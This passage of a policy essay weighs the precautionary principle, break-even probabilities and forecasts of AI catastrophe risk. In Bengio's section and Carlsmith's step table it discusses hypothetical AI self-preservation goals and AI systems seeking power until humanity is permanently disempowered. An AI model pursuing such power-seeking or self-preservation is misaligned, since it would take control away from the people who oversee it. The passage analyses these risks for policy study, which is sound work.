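The process most directly supports study. It can also lead to restrictions, but Stirling stresses that these need not be bans, and mentions licensing, stricter standards, containment, monitoring and liability. He describes the aim as steering innovation, since holding back one technology favors others.

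This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, but it leaves a legislator with two problems. Someone still has to decide what to do after the assessment, and the people who carried it out may disagree about what it supports. Assessment also takes time. Letting developers keep training larger models in the meantime can have the same effect as deciding not to intervene, while stopping them imposes a temporary halt that the government has to justify before the assessment is finished.

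### One release or fifty

A usable precautionary rule has to allow some risk. Stefánsson (2018) proved results in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that illustrate how hard it is to combine such a rule with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends related results to decisions made without reliable probabilities, so an advocate of the rule cannot avoid the difficulty by refusing to give a probability. The natural compromise is to apply the rule only to risks above a threshold, but many risks below the threshold can add up to a large one.

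*Time for caution*, by the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), examined what this means for precautionary principles, and Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics applied Thoma's argument to AI in a reply to Cappelen and colleagues. Each new system may be only slightly more advanced than the last and add very little risk, so the releases may trigger a precautionary rule when judged together even if no single release does.

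Suppose a rule forbids anything with at least a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies plan 50 releases that each have a 0.1 per cent chance. The rule permits every release. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one release causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9 per cent, almost five times the threshold. Applying the rule to each company's combined releases may not solve the problem. If five companies make ten releases each, each company's combined risk is just under one per cent, so the rule still permits them all.

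The 4.9 per cent total depends on the assumptions. If all the releases shared one hidden flaw that would appear either every time or never, the total could be as low as 0.1 per cent. If later models are more dangerous than earlier ones, the total will be higher than 4.9 per cent.

Vredenburgh points out that the principle doesn't specify whether to judge one release or the whole series. Applied to a single release, it may even require going ahead, because the benefits are significant and the added risk is tiny. A rule about the series is also hard to enforce. In the example, the eleventh release takes the total risk past one per cent, but nobody will know the figures so exactly, and the eleventh will look much like the tenth. It seems reasonable to ignore the risks from earlier releases, since a danger that has passed can no longer hurt anyone. But officials go wrong if they count only the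 next release, because the 39 after the eleventh have a combined risk of about 3.8 per cent.

Vredenburgh thinks politicians will probably choose the narrow view, given how they have handled climate change. But they have a good reason to reject it, because a legislature usually sets rules for many releases at once. A law that lets companies release models on certain terms permits every release that meets those terms, so its risk is the combined risk of all those releases. If a regulator instead approves models one by one, the law would have to instruct it to track the total risk across all companies.

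The problem comes largely from the threshold. Someone who weighs the expected harm of each release against its benefit will get roughly the same answer for one release as for fifty similar ones, but that method needs probabilities. Where the danger is gradual, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, Vredenburgh suggests a study that doesn't depend on the scope of any one decision. Central banks test how well the banking system would withstand a sudden shock, and governments could similarly test how far AI has weakened the institutions people depend on. Researchers would first have to work out how to measure this weakening.

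### Bengio's appeal to precaution

Bengio uses the precautionary principle mainly against people who tell him not to worry. Because the stakes are high and there is a plausible case for danger, he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He finds most reassuring arguments fall far short of this. He also says scientific decision theory, applied with humility about what we know, leads to the precautionary principle.

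Bengio's demand for evidence shifts the burden of proof, but only on the modest question of whether AI has been shown to be safe. People can agree that it hasn't and still disagree about whether to fund research, require audits or stop training. Bengio says that a rational decision has to weigh the pros and cons of every choice. He would face Sunstein's objection if he asked for equally strong evidence that restrictions were harmless, but he doesn't ask for this.

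The claim about decision theory needs more argument. Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected value, and writers often present the precautionary principle as an alternative. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two ways of connecting them. We might decide pessimistically because we cannot assign precise probabilities, or we might give extra weight to bad outcomes even when we can. Both positions are respectable, but each needs its own defence, and humility about the evidence supports only the first.

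Bengio's case meets some of Gardiner's conditions better than others. He has reasons to call the danger realistic, including the possibility that some people would deliberately give an AI a goal of self-preservation, and extinction is an unacceptable outcome. It is less clear whether he thinks reliable probabilities are missing. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a five per cent chance of extinction-level harm, and he uses this number to reject the comparison with Pascal's wager, but he trusts such estimates only to some extent and thinks they cannot drive policy alone. His policies do not guarantee a minimum outcome. He says that no available tool is a "silver bullet", and recommends many partial safeguards that together make a catastrophe less likely. Under maximin, making the worst outcome less likely does not count in a policy's favour, so Bengio's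 argument is better read as an informal weighing of probability against harm.

Read that way, it strongly supports his main proposals, which are regulation, work on treaties and much more research into the risks. He wants to start now because laws and treaties take years to set up, and advanced AI might arrive sooner. He goes further when he imagines a world that had solved its coordination problems, where people could avoid any experiment with a "non-trivial risk" of producing an uncontrolled AI. But if each experiment were only slightly more ambitious than the last, the risk from each one might look trivial.

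## Calculating how probable the catastrophe must be

How probable a danger must be before we act depends on how bad it would be and on what we would give up by acting. Most people would refuse to board an aircraft that had a one per cent chance of crashing, though few would cancel a picnic over the same chance of rain. We can roughly estimate the probability needed to justify each measure against an AI catastrophe.

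### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price defends the rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets had warned that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers about the risk, they put it at about one in 100.

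Price wants a much stricter standard than NASA's because an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people rather than a crew of seven. He suggests using the accident rate of commercial aviation. If there are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in ten million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

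The figure is hard to apply because Price doesn't say what in AI corresponds to a flight. It could be one new model, a year of AI development or the entire technology. Fifty models that each met the limit would together carry a risk of up to one in 200,000, which is fifty times the limit if it covers the whole technology.

Price supports his rule with a point from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who says we expect people to consider the consequences of their errors. Emergency rooms try hard not to miss a heart attack, so they examine many people who turn out to be healthy. Criminal courts try hard not to convict the innocent, so they let some guilty people go. Both practices depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A hospital can examine everyone with chest pain because examinations are cheap, but it would not operate on them all. Similarly, a probability high enough to justify studying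 a danger may be far too low to justify a pause in AI development.

Price's rule sets a low threshold for probability, but under it we should still ignore a disaster that is improbable enough. Showing only that a disaster is possible therefore does not show that it meets the threshold. Price partly fills this gap by pointing out that leading AI scientists such as Stuart Russell are worried. Their worry is a reason to think the probability is not minute, but it is not enough to determine which measures the danger would justify.

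### The break-even probability

We can calculate the bar for a particular measure from three quantities. Let C be what the measure costs, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and r the share of the risk that the measure removes. If the probability of catastrophe without the measure is p, the measure lowers it to p × (1 − r), so the expected loss falls by p × r × L. The measure is worth its cost if that saving is larger than C. The break-even probability, written p*, is therefore:

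p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, and that we value preventing each death at $2 million. Then L is $1.6 quadrillion. Suppose also that a measure would remove two per cent of the risk, so r × L is $32 trillion. An audit regime that costs $1.6 billion is then worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. A pause that costs $1.6 trillion, a thousand times as much, is worth having only if the probability is above five per cent, which is also a thousand times as high.

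C has to include everything people give up, not only what the government spends. At $2 million a life, $1.6 trillion is equivalent to 800,000 deaths. If a pause delayed medical treatments that would have saved that many people, those deaths alone would account for the full $1.6 trillion.

The formula uses the probability of catastrophe without the proposed measure, but people who quote a p(doom) rarely say whether theirs assumes this. A reader commenting in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter critical of AI forecasting, gives the example of an asteroid. If we were sure to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but this would be no reason to cancel the deflection. The reader thinks AI has no clear baseline without safety work, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. But the baseline only has to exclude the measure being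 considered. For an audit law, it includes whatever safety work companies would do without the law.

The break-even probability also depends heavily on L. If all eight billion people would die, L is ten times as large and the break-even probability falls to 0.5 per cent. If we also value each life at $10 million, as American agencies roughly do, it falls to 0.1 per cent. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which concerns a lawsuit to stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth, multiplies $5 million by the world's population and finds that the result looks extremely bad for accelerators. With about seven billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth is an expected loss of $35 billion. The article criticises the American judge Richard Posner for using a lower value of life when the probability of death is small. The criticism is fair, because the formula already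 accounts for the small probability and a lower value of life would count it twice. Adding future generations could push the break-even probability towards zero and bring back the problem of Pascal's mugging, so an advocate should show the result for people alive today separately.

### How much of the risk a measure removes

Advocates and critics argue much more about p than about r, although the answer depends equally on both. In the table, only r varies, and the other numbers are the same as in the example.

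| Share of the risk removed (r) | Audits need a probability above | A pause needs a probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.005% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.05% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 0.2% | No probability is high enough |
| Zero or less | No probability is high enough | No probability is high enough |

A pause that removes less than 0.1 per cent of the risk would not be worth $1.6 trillion even if the catastrophe were certain. If a measure raises the risk, r is negative and the measure does more harm the more probable the catastrophe is, so a very high p(doom) is a reason to oppose it.

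We can use r to express the worry that a pause would shift AI development to someone less careful. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a pause would reduce the risk by a twentieth (5 per cent) and a 40 per cent chance that it would increase the risk by the same amount. The expected value of r is then 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5, or one per cent, and the pause is justified only if the probability of catastrophe is above ten per cent. If the two effects were equally likely, r would be zero and there would be no case for the pause on these grounds.

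The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think r is negative for most measures that limit who can have powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that such limits would leave many applications dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all. Fewer researchers would also have the access they need to study safety. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) adds that adversaries can match the most capable models within months, so a restriction may not delay them for long.

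These reasons suggest that r is small, but they do not show that it is negative. A few months could be valuable if defenders used them to repair software, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Their argument also mostly concerns people who misuse AI. If the main danger is a system that nobody can control, more developers means more chances for one of them to build it.

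### Published calculations

Economists have made similar calculations with more elaborate models. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up nearly four per cent of its annual output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He does not claim this was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a one per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person.

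Jones then accounts for limits on how much spending can reduce the risk. In his main case, the risk is one per cent over ten years, spending could eliminate at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would eliminate a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year. Across ten million runs with randomly varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of them. The best amount is zero when the risk is so low, or money reduces it so little, that even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In his simplified formula, with the other main assumptions unchanged, this happens when the risk is below about a third of one per cent.

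The Covid comparison and the value of a life have some basis in evidence, but the assumptions about effectiveness, which correspond to r, are guesses, because nobody knows what spending a year's output on AI safety would achieve. Jones also assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer, so his results support funding safety research much more directly than they support a pause.

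Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that even if the probability of catastrophe is estimated at one per cent, society should be willing to give up at least ten per cent of its consumption every year to avoid the risk. That figure is for removing the risk entirely, and a measure that removed two per cent of the risk would be worth very roughly a fiftieth as much.

A break-even figure is most useful when people disagree about p but their estimates all fall on the same side of it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates that engineered diseases would cancel out the benefits of scientific progress if they posed a yearly death risk of 0.16 per cent, equivalent to a catastrophe that kills half of humanity every 320 years. This is about four times the figure derived from specialists in a forecasting tournament, and about 77 times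 the figure from the tournament's expert forecasters. Although the two groups were far apart, the benefits of science outweigh the danger on either estimate.

### Acting now or waiting

A measure can be worth its cost and still not be urgent. Suppose a government could adopt it now or wait two years for better evidence. Let q be the probability that during those two years the catastrophe happens or becomes impossible for the measure to prevent. By waiting, the government gives up protection worth q × r × L. The most it can save is C, and it saves that much only if it learns that it never needed the measure. Acting now is therefore better whenever q is greater than C / (r × L). This is the same break-even probability as before, but q covers only the two-year wait.

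If someone puts the probability of catastrophe at ten per cent, spread evenly over the next twenty years, about one percentage point falls within a two-year wait. In the example, this is 200 times the probability needed to justify audits, so the government should not wait to introduce them. The pause is justified compared with never pausing, because the total probability of ten per cent exceeds the required five per cent. But the one per cent that falls within the wait is not enough to show that the pause must begin at once.

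This does not prove that the government should wait, since two years of research might not settle anything. The expected cost of waiting is 1% × 2% × $1.6 quadrillion, or $320 billion, a fifth of what the pause costs. If we ignore the small benefit of paying later, waiting is better only when the new evidence has more than a one in five chance of showing that the pause is unnecessary. An advocate of waiting should therefore be able to say what evidence they expect, and when.

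The case for acting now is stronger if the government can stop later. If a quarter of the cost of a pause falls in the first two years and the government could then end it, waiting saves only that quarter, and q needs to be above 1.25 per cent instead of five. But governments may not stop when they should. The lifetime bans on blood donation, for example, outlasted the reasons for them.

The last chance to prevent a catastrophe may also come long before the catastrophe. If the necessary treaty is possible only while a few companies make the specialised chips, and that period might end within two years, a disaster in 2045 could already count towards q. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists problems that people wish earlier governments had tackled, including antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing. Remedies for such problems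 can be so slow that they need to start while the danger is still distant.

### What waiting can teach

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a two per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Waiting for them was sensible because any impact was still years away, observation was cheap and the result was certain to affect what people did next.

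Narayanan and Kapoor think that a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is similar. They call it a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might show whether it is. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and more observation is unlikely to remove it. If they are right, research is very valuable, and a burdensome measure adopted before the results are in could turn out to be unnecessary.

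The AI Futures Project replies that the two dangers differ only in degree. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and in both cases some unknown fact could be decisive. For AI, one such fact is whether future systems will act as agents with their own goals. AI is also much harder to study from a safe distance than an asteroid, because the most informative experiments may require more powerful models, which could bring the danger closer.

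The value of waiting can also be a reason to delay the technology. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. A government that wants to learn more can delay either the law or the AI, and it should prefer whichever delay is easier to undo.

### The timing forecasts of 2026

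To estimate q, we need to know how soon dangerous systems might exist. The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects rapid progress, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August the group said that its forecasts had again moved slightly earlier.

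Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower progress but give no dates. They say that predicting what will follow the AI they describe is like trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project takes this to suggest a delay of 50 to 100 years, but admits it is guessing at their position.

The arrival of an automated coder would not itself be a catastrophe, so we need a further assumption to calculate q. Suppose, purely for illustration, that once the automated coder arrives, there is a ten per cent chance that a catastrophe soon becomes unavoidable. Kokotajlo's median implies a slightly more than 50 per cent chance that the automated coder arrives within two years of October 2026, so q is just over five per cent. For an imaginary sceptic who gives it only a three per cent chance of arriving by then, q is 0.3 per cent.

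In the example, audits are worth introducing immediately on either forecast. A pause is barely worth starting now on Kokotajlo's forecast and clearly not worth starting now on the sceptic's. An advocate of an immediate pause therefore has to take a side in the dispute about timing, while an advocate of audits does not.

Kokotajlo's forecast is not a secure basis for doing so, because its median moved by more than a year in three months and may well move again. But critics who give no dates offer no figure to use instead.

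### Who has to prove what

When p and q are this uncertain, people often argue about the burden of proof instead. Price places it on those who dismiss the danger. He argues that wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would do so much harm that setting it aside requires a very strong case. He asks whether the critics have realistically estimated their own chance of being wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of justification on those who want restrictions. In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they decline to examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because advocates use high estimates to justify limiting people's freedom. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their 2026 essay, they call for a stronger justification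 when a measure responds to harm that has not yet occurred, burdens companies that would not themselves cause the harm, or relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary legislation.

The two positions are compatible for many decisions. Price discusses ignoring the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not want to ignore it, since they support more funding for research on AI risks. One can accept both burdens of proof by using the highest credible estimate of p to decide whether to ignore a danger and the lowest to decide whether to restrict people's freedom. If credible estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the audits in the example pass at either end. The pause passes at 10 per cent but fails at 0.1 per cent, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses.

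Neither side's reason is sufficient in the case of a pause. Price's point about the harm done by errors applies in both directions, because a mistaken pause would also harm people, some of whom might die for lack of a treatment. The liberal principle, taken strictly, would prevent a government from restricting anything until every reasonable person agreed about the danger. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early 2020 some people thought a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about, because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. By the time nobody could reasonably reject those assumptions, it was too late for early measures. The group admits that it chose a warning that came true, and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as one that did not.

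Lost liberty can also be counted in C. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it is unclear how to put a price on violating a principle. That is true, but we can still calculate how much the lost liberty would have to be worth to change the result, and people can then say whether they think it is worth that much. For example, if a pause would have a financial cost of $1.6 trillion and the probability of catastrophe is twice the break-even figure for that cost, the lost liberty would have to be worth more than another $1.6 trillion.

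### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather avoid the calculation by choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Their examples include funding research, requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent, protecting whistleblowers, building early-warning systems, and screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar products.

To include this in the formula, let B be the benefit of a measure if no catastrophe is coming. The break-even probability becomes (C − B) / (r × L). If audits cost $1.6 billion and prevent $1 billion of ordinary fraud and hacking, the break-even probability falls from 0.005 per cent to about 0.002 per cent. If B is at least as large as C, the measure is worth having at any probability, provided it does not raise the risk. An adviser who expects a dispute over p(doom) should look for measures of this kind first.

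But a policy that is useful at a low probability may be inadequate at a high one, as a reader of their essay objected. Suppose a pause would remove 20 per cent of the risk and audits only two per cent. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.01 per cent, audits have a net benefit of $1.6 billion and the pause has a net loss of nearly $1.6 trillion. If the probability is ten per cent, the net benefit is about $3.2 trillion for audits and $30 trillion for the pause. A government that chose only audits because they have a net benefit in both cases would give up about $27 trillion in expected benefit if the higher figure were right. A government that chose the pause would lose far less if the lower figure were right, but if it thought low figures far more credible, it would be much more likely to regret its choice.

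Another commenter in AI as Normal Technology points out that preparing for one possible future often makes another worse, and that any choice between them reflects a judgement of how likely each is. Narayanan and Kapoor face this problem when they recommend cautiously promoting competition and the open release of models, since they concede that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Their advice is reasonable only if such an AI is fairly improbable, or if governments would have time to change course.

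## Estimating the probability and judging the estimate

A break-even probability is of little use without an estimate to compare it with. Most published estimates for AI come from multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards a catastrophe, surveying researchers, or running forecasting tournaments.

### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2021, Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

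| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
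| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about five per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than ten per cent, without giving new figures for the steps. Raising the first step from 65 to 85 per cent and the third from 40 to 60 would roughly double the original product, and few people could say with confidence which of those figures is better. When Carlsmith put in low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He reports that even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

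The result also depends on how many steps the author chooses. Someone who knows little about a step may put it at 50 per cent. Two such steps give 25 per cent, four give about 6 and six give less than 2, though the danger is the same. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes an example from 2015. The forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving him an even chance of surviving each. Silver probably forgot that a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones. Similarly, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to stop them, we should expect those efforts to fail again more often than we would have guessed beforehand.

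Carlsmith knew about both problems. He tried a version with three steps and again got about five per cent, but admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that AI could seize power without every step coming true, so the product is a lower bound on the danger he describes.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate p(doom), the chance of destruction, by multiplying the chances that each of their four survival stories (a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight) fails. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones have failed, p(doom) is 6.25 per cent. It rises to about 66 per cent if each story has a 10 per cent chance, and falls to 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. A ninefold difference in confidence in each story therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference in p(doom).

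They nevertheless conclude that the chance is at least five per cent, because each story faces difficulties that make 90 per cent confidence unreasonable. They point out that if there is a 20 per cent chance that extremely powerful AI will one day exist, anyone who wants to keep p(doom) below five per cent must be at least 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight will then work. This calculation is a good way to work out what an optimist is committed to, but it is less useful as an estimate, because the inputs are invented to illustrate types of opinion. It doesn't show that an optimist who is 80 per cent sure of alignment or oversight is wrong.

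### Asking researchers

A survey avoids relying on one person's judgement. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, and Bengio cites the five per cent median from its 2023 survey. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that critics have alleged serious flaws in the survey, including non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't.

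Uneven response rates can greatly change a survey's result. Suppose that 800 researchers would put the risk at 1 per cent and 200 would put it at 20 per cent. The median of all 1,000 is 1 per cent. But if a tenth of the unworried researchers reply and three-fifths of the worried ones do, the survey gets 80 answers of 1 per cent and 120 of 20 per cent, so its median is 20 per cent. The bias could also run the other way, if worried researchers were less likely to reply. More replies in the same proportions would not correct the bias, so the organisers have to find out what the people who did not reply think.

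The wording of the question can matter even more. In a survey of 912 college graduates that titotal describes, the median answer for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent. The researchers then asked again, this time giving examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asking people to fill in the number in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the answers, but asking for a percentage may equally have raised the earlier ones, since people rarely use percentages below one. At least one of the two medians must be very wrong, but the survey doesn't show which. Specialists are more used to small probabilities than graduates in general, but the wording may still affect their answers.

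Surveys can also ask about each step separately. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates surveyed 42 people from communities that already discuss AI risk, using steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Asked directly how likely an out-of-control AI would be to cause a catastrophe if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities), they gave an average of 23.2 per cent. Multiplying their average answers for the steps gave 18.7 per cent. The 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert were much more worried, at 39.1 per cent, and nearly all of the difference came from one step. They put the chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity at about 76 per cent, against 57 per cent for the whole group. Bates suspects that people become experts in this subject because they are already worried, so their higher figure is weak evidence that the danger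 is greater. Asking about each step still shows where respondents disagree, which a single overall probability would have hidden.

### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to improve on surveys was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

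Because nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers also used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the better they predict each other's forecasts. If everybody expects the others to think hard and move towards the truth, the best strategy should be to do the same. This has worked for questions such as the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for AI extinction, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth, and they fear that future forecasters will copy the medians from 2022.

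Those medians, for extinction caused by AI by 2100, were 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. Among the superforecasters, the highest quarter of estimates started at only 1 per cent. The superforecasters were also much less worried than the AI experts about AI catastrophes short of extinction, which the tournament asked about separately.

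Four months of paid argument hardly narrowed the gap, and the organisers wrote that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups then looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Much of their disagreement came from general views about how the world works rather than from facts about AI.

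We can now check some of the short-term forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, on subjects including renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. This gives no general reason to prefer either the 0.38 per cent estimate or the 3 per cent one.

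Both groups seem to have underestimated progress in AI itself. Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6 per cent. An adviser should confirm these figures in the institute's own report before quoting them. If they are right, the superforecasters' low estimate of the danger deserves less trust to the extent that they based it on slow progress. They may not have done so, since someone can expect AI to improve quickly and still think people will keep control of it. The advances were also closely related, so both groups may have made the same mistake several times.

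The tournament's medians are also old. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so anyone who quotes them in 2026 should give that date.

### No past cases, no theory and no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, to a theory, or to personal judgement. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

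Past cases can't tell us the probability of an AI catastrophe because nothing in history is similar enough to serve as a reference class. Even a good reference class may not be enough. titotal takes more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern, and extends the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a chance of three in a billion over the next fifty years. But the data only cover attacks with up to thousands of deaths, and the extension runs to billions. If the true curve bends down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times too high. The slope also changed considerably over the fifty years. There is far less data on harm from AI, and it concerns today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

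A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the burglar is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroid researchers are in a slightly similar position, since they can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level intelligence would need by comparing computers with brains. That comparison depends on doubtful assumptions, and even if it were right, it would not show whether people could control the result.

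The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. The tournament's forecasters had to explain their reasoning, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that they had mostly speculated in the way anyone might. One worry was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. A more reassuring suggestion was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. These possibilities are reasonable to consider, but nobody can derive a probability of 3 per cent from them.

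We often trust people who cannot explain their judgement if they have usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI extinction, and that an ordinary track record cannot show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. How many forecasts would we need before F was 95 per cent likely to have the better score?

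The answer depends on how we score them. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Write ε for G's floor, here 0.01. The steps are then:

1. The forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which is one event in a hundred.
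2. On those events, F's average advantage is of the order of ε in the logarithmic score and ε² in the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to about ε² and ε³, or one part in ten thousand and one in a million.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than this, with a variance of about 0.1. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts.
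5. To make luck smaller than the advantage, we therefore need about 1/ε⁴ forecasts for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With a floor of 1 per cent, that is about a hundred million forecasts by the logarithmic score and a trillion by the Brier score, both more than any forecaster will ever make.

The numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events, so one may get luckier questions. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out and, with the other assumptions unchanged, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under either score. About a thousand might be enough if the questions were only about rare events. If G gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, that alone would be suspicious, because the chance of that would be about 5 per cent if G were right. So we could test whether a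 forecaster exaggerates small risks, although hardly anyone has a long enough record of forecasting them. The stronger of the two objections is that the test would still not show that the forecaster's skill carries over to AI.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are inflated. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Both groups then spend their time among colleagues who agree with them. Carlsmith likewise says that the people he discussed AI risk with most were his friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for being concerned about it.

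People can also overestimate a probability out of modesty. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 per cent sure that nothing will happen, and says 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Knowing little about an event is a poor reason to give it a substantial probability, since most events we could describe never happen.

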